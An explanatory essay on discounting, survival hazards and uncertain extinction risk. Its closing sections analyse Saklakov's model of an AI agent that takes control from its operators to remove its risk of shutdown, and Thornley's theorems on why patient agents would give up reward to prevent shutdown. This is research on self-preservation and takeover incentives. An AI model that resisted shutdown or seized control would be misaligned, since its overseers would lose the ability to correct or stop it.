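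A low constant hazard is not enough for this test. At a hazard of 0.1%, the risk-averse agent still discounts at 2.1%. It is less likely to die soon, but it also has a longer expected life to lose, and in this example the second effect keeps its discount rate above k. Bommier finds the same two effects for hazards that change with age. A higher risk of death at 70 makes a risk-averse person more impatient at 70, but slightly less impatient at 30, because it reduces the number of years she can expect to lose by dying then.

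The difference matters for explaining historical changes in discounting as well as for experiments. Bommier imagines Americans aged 30 who discounted at 4% a year in 1937, and calculates how the fall in death rates by 1960 would have changed their discount rate. If pure time preference accounted for most of the 4%, the rate would have fallen only to about 3.75%. With a risk-averse value of life like the one above, it would have fallen to about 2.26%. These calculations assume particular preferences, so they don't show which model is right.

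He does cite two studies of how discount rates vary between groups. Emily Lawrance used American household data, and John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied military personnel choosing between a lump sum and a pension. Both found higher discount rates in groups with higher mortality, such as people with less education or lower incomes. The discount rates differed by much more than the death rates, which fits risk aversion better than simple survival weights. But poorer people also find it harder to borrow, which alone could make them prefer money sooner.

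The source of the 3% also affects how much an agent should pay for safety, in cases where it can buy any. Bommier and colleagues compare two planners with the same constant hazard and the same discount rate, one with pure time preference and the other with risk aversion. The risk-averse planner values a reduction in the hazard more, by a factor of

1 + ρ/λ

where ρ is the first planner's rate of pure time preference. With ρ at 2% and λ at 1%, the factor is 3. Lowering this year's risk of collapse by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 0.033 units of present utility to the first planner and 0.1 to the second, if both receive utility at a rate of 1. At a pure time preference of 1.5% and Stern's hazard of 0.1%, the factor would be 16. In a simulation of climate policy by Bommier and colleagues, changing to the risk-averse planner affected the recommended policy about as much as multiplying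 the risk of collapse by 100.

Risk aversion over a total is easier to accept for one person's life than for a society, where it can conflict with what is best for each person. *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) extends the idea to generations. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss decides whether two people both get lives worth 10 or both get 0. Under a second policy, the toss decides which of them gets a life worth 9.9, and the other gets 0. Each person's expected utility is 5 under the first policy and 4.95 under the second, but a planner with a k of 2% prefers the second because it removes the chance that both get nothing. The impartial benefactor imagined by Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern would choose the first. Bommier and colleagues acknowledge this debate and don't claim that the risk-averse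 planner is the better one.

*Once Upon a Time Preference* goes further and derives zero pure time preference from a set of conditions on rational choice, while allowing a richer attitude to risk than the standard model does. Someone who wants to keep pure time preference would have to reject at least one of those conditions.

### When a single rate is good enough

A defender of discount rates can accept nearly all of this and still use a rate. A risk-neutral planner loses nothing by doing so if the hazard is constant and the same under every option, and the ending would be equally good or bad under each. A council choosing between two designs for a sea wall, for example, doesn't change the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Tarsney's point that richer societies could deflect asteroids hardly matters unless a policy is large enough to affect the growth of the world economy.

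The hazard doesn't have to be perfectly constant either. Suppose it is 0.8% a year for 15 years and 1.2% for the next 15. A flat rate of 1% gives the right weight at the end of 30 years. Its largest error comes at year 15, when the weight is about 3% too low. Errors in the forecast benefits of a sea wall are likely to be much larger.

Open modelling also has drawbacks. Mintz-Woo points out that an analyst who lists extinction as an outcome has to decide how bad it would be, even when the answer changes nothing. The analyst also has to estimate its probability, and experience can mislead. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI has to learn about its environment, the chance of death it expects on the path it follows falls towards zero as it survives, even if the true risk does not. This happens because AIXI only ever observes its own survival, which it treats as evidence that it is safe.

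The defence is weaker for a risk-averse planner. Her 3% discount rate is accurate for small changes to a steady stream of utility, but a project that doubled the stream would change the rate, so she would have to compare the whole distribution of lifetime totals with and without the project.

A shared hazard also doesn't justify a single discount rate if some benefits would outlast the agent and others would not. At a hazard of 2% per period, the woman with the orchard should give full weight to fruit that the village will get in 30 periods without her help, and a weight of 0.545 to fruit she wants only for herself. Both benefits come from the same trees on the same date, so no single rate can weight both correctly.

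## Uncertain hazards, falling hazards and known end dates

Among fixed hazards, only a constant hazard known to the agent gives the same weights as a constant discount factor. Other hazards change the pattern of discounting, and some leave the agent with almost no impatience. Throughout this section, the agent has no pure time preference, is risk-neutral and gets no utility after it ends, so it weights utility at time t by S(t), its probability of surviving to t.

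### A known end date

If an agent knows it will last through period 40 and end immediately afterwards, S(t) is 1 through period 40 and 0 after that. The agent values a reward in any period through 40 as much as the same reward today, and it gives no weight to later rewards. It would therefore wait 40 periods for 101 units rather than take 100 now.

Suppose the agent gets the same choice in every period. It waits through period 10, but from period 11 it takes the 100, because the 150 would come too late. It still doesn't care when a reward comes within its lifetime, and it would have made the same choices in advance. But an observer who didn't know the end date might think that the agent had suddenly lost its patience.

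An agent may also know the latest possible date of its ending but not the actual date. If its ending is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 100 periods, S(t) = 1 − t/100 and the hazard is 1/(100 − t). The hazard is 1% per period at the start, 2% at period 50 and 10% at period 90. At the start, the agent values 150 units in 30 periods at 105, so it chooses them over 100 units now. If it survives to period 50, it has only a 40% chance of lasting another 30 periods, so it values the same offer at 60 and takes the 100. As with Yaari's ageing consumer, the rising hazard makes the agent less patient.

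### A constant hazard that the agent doesn't know

Suppose that the hazard is constant, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 3% per period. The agent should calculate its chance of survival at each hazard and discount by the average of those two chances, not at the average hazard of 2%.

| Periods ahead | Survival at 1% | Survival at 3% | Average of the two | Survival at a known 2% |
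|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.401 | 0.570 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

The agent's chance of surviving 300 periods is about ten times what it would be with a known hazard of 2%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the hazard is 1%, because at 3% the agent would almost certainly not survive that long. As the agent looks further ahead, its discount rate approaches the lower hazard.

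Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain why people and animals in experiments tend to discount steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness of the discounting.

To get a hyperbola from a hazard, suppose that the agent's belief about λ follows a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/β. For a given mean, a larger α means that the agent is more certain of the hazard. The density is

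f(λ) = [βᵅ/Γ(α)] λᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βλ)

where Γ(α) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over the agent's belief gives

S(t) = [βᵅ/Γ(α)] ∫₀^∞ λᵅ⁻¹ e^(−(β + t)λ) dλ

The integral has the same form as the one that defines Γ(α), with β + t in the exponent, and it equals Γ(α)/(β + t)ᵅ. So

S(t) = (β/(β + t))ᵅ

With α = 1 this is 1/(1 + t/β), a hyperbola with k = 1/β. If α and β both grow while the mean α/β stays the same, the agent becomes more certain of its hazard and S(t) approaches an exponential.

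With α = 1 and β = 50, the average hazard is again 2%. The agent values 150 units in 30 periods at 150 × 50/80, or about 94, so it takes 100 now instead. But if both rewards are 30 periods further away, the 100 is worth 62.5 and the 150 is worth about 68, so it prefers the 150. Adding the same delay to both rewards changes the agent's choice whenever that delay is more than ten periods.

None of this requires the agent to dislike waiting. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's hypothesis includes no such aversion, because the value of a delayed reward is its expected value. A hyperbolic curve in someone's choices is therefore not, on its own, evidence of pure time preference.

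It is less clear whether uncertain hazards explain the experiments. Adult death rates rise with age, which should make people discount more steeply over longer delays. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy 2005) shows that a person's expected hazard could still fall if she was very unsure of her own frailty, because each year she survived would be evidence that she was robust. But published death rates already average over frail and robust people and still rise through adult life, so someone who bases her beliefs on them should expect a rising hazard.

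Halevy's other suggestion, that the risk may be of a broken promise rather than the subject's death, is more plausible. Suppose a subject thinks that 20% of experimenters never pay what they promise for later, and the rest always do. She values £110 in a year at £88, so she prefers £100 now. If the choice is between £100 in ten years and £110 in eleven, the same doubt reduces both amounts by 20%, and she prefers the £110. Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after they had learned to trust the person making the promise.

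### Why a survivor keeps to its plans

An agent that doesn't know its hazard learns something by surviving. Agents with high hazards mostly end early, so one that is still there at time s has reason to think that its own hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its original belief by the chance of surviving to s at each hazard, e^(−λs). This turns a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β into one with parameters α and β + s, and its average estimate of the hazard falls to

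α/(β + s)

With α = 1 and β = 50, the estimate starts at 2% and falls to 1.25% after 30 periods and about 0.33% after 250. AIXI, a theoretical agent, makes the same kind of inference, and its estimate of its own risk of death falls towards zero. The inference is sound if the original belief was reasonable, but an agent whose true hazard is 2% will underestimate it by more the longer it survives.

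The agent also becomes more patient. At the start it took 100 units over 150 in 30 periods. After surviving 30 periods, it values 150 units in another 30 periods at 150 × 80/110, or about 109, so it waits. It still keeps to its plans as its patience changes. At time s, its chance of reaching a later time t is S(t)/S(s). The weight on every future date is divided by the same S(s), so the ratio between any two weights stays the same. At the start, the agent preferred 150 units in period 60 to 100 in period 30, and it still does when period 30 comes.

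An immortal agent with a hyperbolic pure time preference behaves differently. Suppose it gives utility d periods away the weight 1/(1 + 0.02d), with d always measured from the current period. At the start, its weights match those of the agent with the unknown hazard, so it also prefers 150 in period 60 to 100 in period 30. But in period 30, it values the 150 at only 94 and takes the 100. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart only by their later choices.

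Halevy proves a general version of this. Let φ(d) be the weight that pure time preference gives to a delay d. At time 0 the full weight on date t is φ(t)S(t), and at time s it is φ(t − s)S(t)/S(s). The factor S(t) appears in both, so it can't cause a change of plan. The two sets of weights agree on every choice only if φ(t − s) is proportional to φ(t), which, given continuity, is true only of exponential functions. An agent that updates its beliefs properly therefore keeps to its plans if and only if its discount factor is constant, whatever its hazard. Zero pure time preference meets this condition because its discount factor is constant at γ = 1.

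The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to uncertainty about the discount rate and argued in 2001 that governments should use lower rates for later benefits. Halevy notes, following Omar Azfar, that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a government considers pure time preferences of 1% and 3% equally likely to be right and averages the discount weights they imply. A century later it has no new evidence about which rate is right, so it averages the same weights again, measuring delays from the new date, and may reject its earlier plan. If the 1% and 3% were hazards, surviving the century would be evidence for the lower one and would raise its probability from 50% to about 88%, so the government would keep its plan.

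If survival discounting can't cause reversals, it can't explain why people seem to change their minds. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin discuss an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would choose seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but as April approaches they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean either a difference between separate choices with short and long delays or a change of mind about a single choice as time passes. Sozou's model explains the first but not the second.

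They also claim that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, since a falling estimate of the hazard should make the person more determined not to postpone the work. The formula doesn't support this, because the ratio of the weights on 1 April and 15 April never changes. The claim would be true of an agent who treated her average estimate as the known hazard. With an estimate of 2%, she plans to take 100 units in period 30 rather than 150 in period 60. By period 30 her estimate has fallen to 1.25%, and she decides to wait for the 150. She changes her plan because she ignored her uncertainty at the start.

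Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals towards impatience by adding uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may eat the fruit at any time. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen in period 20, the blackberries are worth 140 and should ripen in period 50, and the crows pose a 2% hazard per period. Seen from the start, each bush has a 1.5% chance of ripening in each period before its expected date. The raspberries are initially worth about 72 and the blackberries about 79, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by period 20, the bird switches to the raspberries, which are now worth 100. The blackberries are then worth only about 95, because much of their initial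 value came from the chance that they would ripen early.

The bird gains by switching and could have planned to do so from the start, even though the switch looks like a loss of patience. Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution may have built such responses into animals and people as urges, which then mislead them when the timing of a reward is unusual. A reversal in those cases is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the animal values later welfare less.

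### Learning agents with unknown hazards

Two efforts to apply Sozou's idea to reinforcement learning differ in how they treat the information an agent gains by surviving. Fedus and colleagues considered an agent that repeats a task many times. Each attempt has a hazard λ that is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed until the attempt ends, and the agent doesn't observe it. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k (the Gamma case with α = 1), the right weight at the start of an attempt for a reward at time t is 1/(1 + kt).

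Standard learning algorithms need a constant discount factor, so Fedus and colleagues built the hyperbola out of many constant factors. Writing γ for e^(−λ), the average over hazards becomes an average over values of γ:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) γᵗ dγ

Their agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each of several values of γ, then combines the estimates using these weights. They tested it in a simple environment called Pathworld, where longer paths bring larger rewards but more risk. They also tested it on Atari games and found that learning over several horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong agent at the time. This gain did not depend on hyperbolic discounting, so it isn't evidence that an unknown hazard is a good model of the games.

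Schultheis and colleagues object that this agent's policy is static. It applies the weights 1/(1 + kt) afresh at every step, as though it had learned nothing from surviving. Unless it can tell from its observations how long it has survived, it will behave like the immortal agent with a hyperbolic pure time preference and abandon plans that an agent that learned from its survival would keep.

Schultheis and colleagues instead use the survivor's weights, S(t)/S(s). Their continuous-time Bellman equation replaces the constant λ with the current estimate α/(β + s), so the best action can depend on the agent's age as well as its state. They solve the equation approximately with a neural network. They also estimate the discount function from an agent's decisions, and they test both methods on two simulated problems. Such an estimate gives the shape of the discount function, but it can't show whether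 that shape comes from a hazard or from a pure time preference that changes with age in the same way.

### When the hazard falls

A hazard may also really fall, as when a new machine survives its early faults. Take

h(t) = c/(1 + t)

The accumulated hazard up to time t is c·ln(1 + t), so S(t) = (1 + t)⁻ᶜ. This is the Gamma formula with α = c and β = 1. An agent that knows its hazard falls this way makes the same choices as one learning about a constant hazard.

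Since c·ln(1 + t) grows without limit, the survival probability tends to zero and the agent is certain to end eventually. Its expected lifetime is the area under S(t), which is 1/(c − 1) if c is above 1 and infinite otherwise. In the Gamma case, the expected lifetime is β/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. Sozou's exact hyperbola has α = 1, so its expected lifetime is infinite.

A hazard that falls faster can leave the agent with a real chance of lasting forever. If

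h(t) = 0.01e^(−0.02t)

the hazard accumulated over all time is only 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and S(t) levels off at e^(−0.5), or about 61%. In general, survival tends to zero if the accumulated hazard is infinite and stays above zero if it is finite. The four hazards below all start at 1% per period.

| Hazard at time t | Survival to 100 periods | Survival to 1,000 | Survival to 10,000 | Expected lifetime |
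|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 |
| 2/(200 + t) | 0.444 | 0.028 | 0.0004 | 200 |
| 1/(100 + t) | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.01e^(−0.02t) | 0.649 | 0.607 | 0.607 | infinite |

An agent's expected lifetime can be infinite even when a long life is unlikely. In the third row, half of the agents end within 100 periods. The expected number of periods survived is about 240 if we count up to period 1,000 and about 920 if we count up to period one million, and it grows without limit as we count further.

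In both of the last two rows, any constant stream of positive utility has an infinite expected value, so the problems that a constant hazard had removed are back, including Arrow's example of a tiny benefit in every later period. Schultheis and colleagues prove that bounded rewards have a finite value when α is above 1, and that the value becomes infinite when α is 1 or less. (They require only that rewards be bounded below in the second case, but the rewards need to stay above some positive number. A stream of zeros is worth zero at any α.)

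Many decisions avoid the difficulty. If two options differ only over a finite number of periods, the agent can weight the differences by S(t), add them up, and ignore the infinite future after those periods, which is the same either way. With the hazard in the last row, the agent has about an 80% chance of surviving 30 periods, so it values 150 units in period 30 at about 120 and prefers them to 100 now.

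If some small risk always remains, the expected lifetime and the value of a permanent benefit are finite, but they depend almost entirely on the size of that risk, for which there may be no evidence. If the last hazard falls towards one in a million per period instead of zero, the expected lifetime is about 607,000 periods. If it falls towards one in two million, the expected lifetime is about 1.2 million periods, and the value of a permanent benefit doubles too. No one could distinguish the two risks by watching an agent for 1,000 periods, since the chance of surviving that long differs by only about 0.05%.

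### A criterion for a future that may never end

The theorem that Chichilnisky and colleagues prove for extinction discounting requires a finite expected number of people. Their mixed criterion, with its extra term for the very distant future, applies when humanity has some chance ω of never going extinct. With a for the degree of pessimism, it ranks policies by the expected value of

(1 − ω) Σₜ qₜ Σ u(yᵢ) + ω [a · lim inf u(yᵢ) + (1 − a) · lim sup u(yᵢ)]

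The first part covers futures that end. The number qₜ is the probability that generation t exists, given that extinction eventually happens, and the inner sum again runs over that generation's members. The second part covers futures that never end and depends only on utility in the very long run. If utility keeps fluctuating, lim inf is the lowest level it keeps returning to and lim sup is the highest. A fully pessimistic planner sets a to 1 and uses only lim inf. If utility settles down, the two limits are equal and a has no effect.

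This answers Chichilnisky's objection about the dictatorship of the present, because a permanent change in the very distant future can outweigh a benefit today. It also keeps the total finite, provided that utility is bounded and the expected number of people is finite in the futures that end. The total is still infinite for h(t) = c/(1 + t) when c is 1 or less, because the chance of surviving forever is then zero, so the second part disappears and the first part is infinite.

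The criterion has a strange effect on decisions about the nearer future. Since S(t) = ω + (1 − ω)qₜ, the first part weights utility at date t by S(t) − ω instead of S(t). With the hazard that leaves a 61% chance of lasting forever, and one person per period, the weight is 0.393 now and 0.192 in 30 periods. A benefit of 150 in 30 periods is then worth only about 73 now, compared with 120 under survival discounting, so the planner takes the 100 now.

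The planner has become less patient because the criterion disregards both benefits in any future that never ends, since neither changes the long-run level of utility. But people would enjoy the 150 units just as much if humanity lasted forever. Counting temporary benefits in those futures would restore the weight S(t), but it would also bring back the infinite totals. Disregarding these benefits matters more the longer humanity survives. If humanity reaches period 200, its chance of lasting forever is about 99%, so temporary benefits have lost nearly all their weight, however large the population's immediate needs. Chichilnisky and colleagues offer the formula as an example that avoids dictatorship by either the present or the future. It does avoid both, but it is much less attractive as a guide to everyday policy.

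### Discounting when extinction risk declines

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also discounts utility only for the risk of catastrophe, but he argues that this risk changes over time. He thinks it is unusually high now because people have acquired the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk could fall substantially. Discounting the distant future at today's rate would then greatly undervalue it.

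Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next century shows how much long-run survival depends on whether the risk later falls. If the risk stays at one in six every century, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about one chance in 80 million of surviving 10,000. If the risk starts at one in six but halves every century, the chance is about 70% for both periods.

Doubt that the risk will fall like this is not enough to justify a constant discount rate. New technologies could bring new dangers as fast as people learn to control the old ones, so suppose there is only a 10% chance that the risk halves every century and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 7%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk halves, and it never falls much lower. Ord concludes that the distant future should be discounted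 at the rate for the safest world that is still plausible. Doubt that we live in that world reduces the future's weight once, by a fixed proportion, rather than again every century.

How distant the future has to be depends on the numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a similar argument about two constant hazards. It reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high, and concludes that anyone who finds both estimates equally credible should discount at a rate much closer to Ng's. The table uses 0.01% for Ng's estimate.

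| Years ahead | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 0.01% | Average of the two | Constant yearly hazard with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.636 | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.017% |

Over a century, the right rate is almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. Even after 1,000 years, it is closer to the middle than to Ng's figure, and the inference holds only over much longer periods. Uncertainty about a constant hazard makes little difference for a sea wall or climate policy judged mainly by its effects over the next few centuries.

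*Extinction risk and longtermism* also objects that most catastrophes would not kill everyone. A nuclear war might destroy civilisation but leave survivors whose descendants last a very long time. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes such catastrophes, so treating all of it as extinction hazard would give too little weight to benefits that could still reach those descendants.

Ord's argument also makes infinite totals hard to avoid. If the planner assigns even a 1% chance to the hazard falling fast enough, S(t) never drops below some positive number, and with a constant population the expected number of future people is infinite. To keep it finite, she has to be certain that a lasting hazard or a final date will end humanity in every case. The universe may eventually become uninhabitable as it runs down, but that is so far away that almost none of the resulting total would come from the next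 million years.

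## Hazards the agent can change

A patient agent with a hazard of 2% per period and an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.98 make the same choices between streams of reward. They no longer agree once they can pay for safety. Suppose each receives r units of utility in every period and can buy a device that permanently halves any hazard it faces. The immortal agent faces none, so the device is worth nothing to it. The patient agent's expected lifetime would rise from 50 periods to 100, so it would pay up to 50r. (This assumes that the ending is worth zero and r is positive.)

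### What a lower hazard is worth

With a discount factor γ and a constant hazard p, an agent values its future, including the current period, at

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The product γ(1 − p) is 0.98 for all three agents in the table below, so each values its future at 50r. They differ in how much they would gain from a lower hazard.

| Source of impatience | γ | Hazard p | Value now | Value with the hazard halved | Value with no hazard |
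|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | 1 | 2% | 50r | 100r | unlimited |
| Some of each | 0.99 | 1.01% | 50r | 67r | 100r |
| Pure time preference only | 0.98 | 0 | 50r | 50r | 50r |

We can therefore also learn why an agent is impatient by asking what it would pay for safety. This test works only if the agent is risk-neutral about its lifetime total, because risk aversion also makes safety more valuable.

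If γ is 1, the agent values its future at r/p, so halving the hazard p doubles that value, however small p already is. If γ is below 1, the value cannot exceed r/(1 − γ), which is 100r when γ is 0.99. An agent close to that limit has little to gain from more safety.

| Lasting change in the hazard | Value at γ = 1 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 50r to 100r | 34r to 50r |
| 1% to 0.5% | 100r to 200r | 50r to 67r |
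| 0.1% to 0.05% | 1,000r to 2,000r | 91r to 95r |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 10,000r to 20,000r | 99.0r to 99.5r |

For the agent with a γ of 0.99, a hazard of 2% accounts for about two-thirds of its discounting, so halving the hazard makes a large difference. A hazard of 0.1% accounts for less than a tenth.

The same arithmetic applies to a society that can reduce its own risk of extinction. Suppose the extinction hazard is Stern's 0.1% a year and a policy would permanently cut it to 0.05%. A planner with no pure time preference values the policy at 1,000 years of the society's utility. A planner who adds the UK Treasury's pure time preference of 0.5% a year values the future at about 167 years of utility without the policy and 182 with it, so the policy is worth only about 15. Pure time preference has a much smaller effect on the value of a benefit 80 years away, such as protection from a sea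 wall, which the second planner weights only about a third less than the first.

### Temporary and lasting reductions

Most precautions don't last for ever. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 can remove the hazard for the current period only, after which p returns to its old level. If the agent reaches the next period, its future from then on is worth r/p. The precaution saves that future with probability p, so it is worth

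p × r/p = r

The value of one period of complete safety does not depend on the size of the hazard. An agent with a 10% hazard and an agent with a 0.1% hazard would each give up exactly one period's utility for that safety. The agent in more danger is a hundred times as likely to need the protection, but it can expect only a hundredth as much life afterwards. Removing the hazard for n periods is worth n periods' utility, so removing it permanently has unlimited value.

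A pure time preference lowers the value of a safe period to γpr/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which does depend on the hazard. At γ = 0.99, one safe period is worth about 0.50r if the hazard is 1% and only 0.09r if it is 0.1%.

David Thorstad made the point about one safe period in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), a paper on human extinction that takes a century as the period. If every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, removing this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is one in six or one in 600. Reducing it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. A higher risk doesn't make either reduction more valuable in this model, because it also shortens the future that people would be saving.

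The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 600 in every century after that. Humanity can then expect about 600 more centuries if it survives this one, so removing this century's risk is worth a sixth of that, or 100 centuries. Toby Ord expects a pattern like this. Even if there is only a 10% chance that he is right, and the risk otherwise stays at one in six, removing it for this century is worth about 11 centuries. Anyone who argues that a temporary reduction has enormous value therefore has to defend the claim that later centuries will be much safer, as well as show that this one is dangerous.

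### Paying to remove the risk of shutdown

An AI agent's operators may shut it down, and a sufficiently capable agent might be able to affect whether they do. Saklakov (2026) models this in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* as a hazard that the agent can remove by giving up some reward. In each period the agent earns r, and then its operators shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. At any time it can instead take control from them, which Saklakov calls confrontation. The agent then loses an amount C as well as one period's reward, but permanently ends the risk of shutdown.

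If the agent never confronts its operators, its future is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it does so immediately, its future is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ). Waiting can't help when the hazard and the cost are constant, so the agent has to compare only these two values. Confrontation pays if C is below

C* = r[γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))]

In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. The agent's future is worth 50.25r under its operators' control and 99r without it, before subtracting C. The agent therefore gains from confrontation if C is below 48.75r, or nearly 49 periods of reward.

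The next table gives C* for other hazards and discount factors. A negative C* means the agent would not confront its operators even if C were zero, because it would still lose a period's reward.

| Chance of shutdown per period | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7r | 89.8r | 989r |
| 1% | −0.2r | 48.75r | 908r |
| 0.1% | −0.9r | 8.0r | 499r |
| 0.01% | −1.0r | −0.02r | 90r |

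For any fixed γ below 1, the incentive disappears as the hazard falls. A free confrontation benefits the agent exactly when p, the chance of shutdown per period, is greater than ((1 − γ)/γ)². This threshold is about one in 10,000 at a γ of 0.99 and about one in a million at a γ of 0.999. At a γ of 1 it is zero, so any positive hazard gives the agent an incentive. Saklakov emphasises the opposite limit, in which the hazard stays fixed and γ approaches 1. The incentive then grows without limit, even if the hazard is tiny.

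The γ in this model doesn't have to express a pure time preference. Suppose the agent has none, but in every period it faces a 1% chance of shutdown and a 1% chance of hardware failure, and it can't change the hardware risk. Its future is worth 50.25r with both hazards and 99r after a successful confrontation, so it makes the same choice as Saklakov's agent. The part of a hazard that an agent can't change works like a discount factor, and it limits how much the agent will give up to remove the rest.

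Saklakov's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its figures depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the agent in the main example would need a better than 50.8% chance of success to gain from an attempt, even if C were zero. With a 75% chance, the largest C it would accept falls from 48.75r to 24r.

The agent in the model also cares only about its own stream of reward. If other people would keep pursuing an agent's goals after its shutdown, the agent would have less to gain from staying on, like the woman whose neighbour would tend her orchard. Saklakov does consider an aligned agent, but he represents it by making C larger than any possible gain, so it never confronts its operators by assumption. He also claims that confrontation is optimal under almost any reward function that lacks such a penalty,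 but his own examples include agents without the penalty that would not gain from confrontation because they are too impatient or face too high a cost.

### Thornley's theorem on patience

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a related conclusion without assuming any particular formula for the agent's preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult. The third concerns patience, and it applies to any agent that meets four conditions:

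- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories if they give it the same utility in every period and shutdown comes at the same time in both.
- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

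The theorem also assumes that the agent is patient enough to make some trades between earlier and later utility. A simple case shows how the proof works, with (10, 10) standing for a history in which the agent gets 10 units in an early period and 10 in a later one. Suppose the agent would give up one early unit for two later ones, so it prefers (9, 12) to (10, 10). Suppose also that it would not give up two later units for one early one, so it prefers (10, 10) to (11, 8). By Completeness, the agent must either prefer (10, 10) to a history in which it gets 10 units and then shuts down, prefer the shutdown history, or be indifferent between them.

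- If the agent prefers (10, 10), then by Transitivity it also prefers (9, 12) to 10 units followed by shutdown. It will give up an early unit to avoid the shutdown.
- If it prefers 10 units followed by shutdown, it also prefers that history to (11, 8). It will give up an early unit to bring the shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both of these preferences follow.

In the general statement, an agent that gives up e units in the early period needs a gain of at least ke later to make up for it. A more patient agent has a smaller k, so it will give up more early for the same later gain. An agent with k = 4, for example, would give up at most half a unit early to gain two units later.

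Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Anyone who wanted to use it would expect it to prefer finding 101 facts in the second period to finding 50 in the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first period and spending the second period idle before shutting down. It must then prefer finding nothing in the first period and 101 facts in the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it would give up all 50 facts to keep running. This holds for any discount factor above about 0.495, so the agent could be extremely impatient by most standards and still make this choice. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up as many as 99 facts.

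The theorem shows that the agent would accept some loss to prevent or cause its shutdown, and that a more patient agent would accept a larger loss. Thornley concludes that designers can't rely on such losses to deter a useful agent from interfering with shutdown. The theorem doesn't show which outcome the agent would prefer, or whether it will ever have a chance to influence its shutdown.

In this theorem, Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if, with the time of shutdown held fixed, it doesn't care in what order its utilities come. An agent with no pure time preference and a 2% hazard per period meets this definition, but it seems impatient in ordinary choices because it takes 100 units now over 150 in 30 periods. An observer who saw only its choices between rewards could therefore badly underestimate how much the agent would give up to avoid shutdown.

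Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, for example by giving them less reward for discovering facts later. He thinks this is promising, but that an agent that hardly values future reward is of little use for long tasks. The source of the impatience also matters. Saklakov's formula gives an agent with a γ of 0.9 and a 1% hazard the same weights on future reward as an agent with a γ of 0.99 and a 10% hazard, since both multiply the weight by 0.891 each period. The agent with the lower γ would not remove its hazard even for free, while the other would give up almost 90r to remove its own. Designers who wanted an agent to resist shutdown less would therefore have to lower γ, because threatening it with more frequent shutdown would make it look just as impatient but give it more reason to resist.

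### What the agent learns from a request

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's results don't show that it would be hard to shut down an AI agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. He focuses mainly on Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can influence its shutdown button without giving anything up. According to the theorem, if the agent would rather keep running and meets six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

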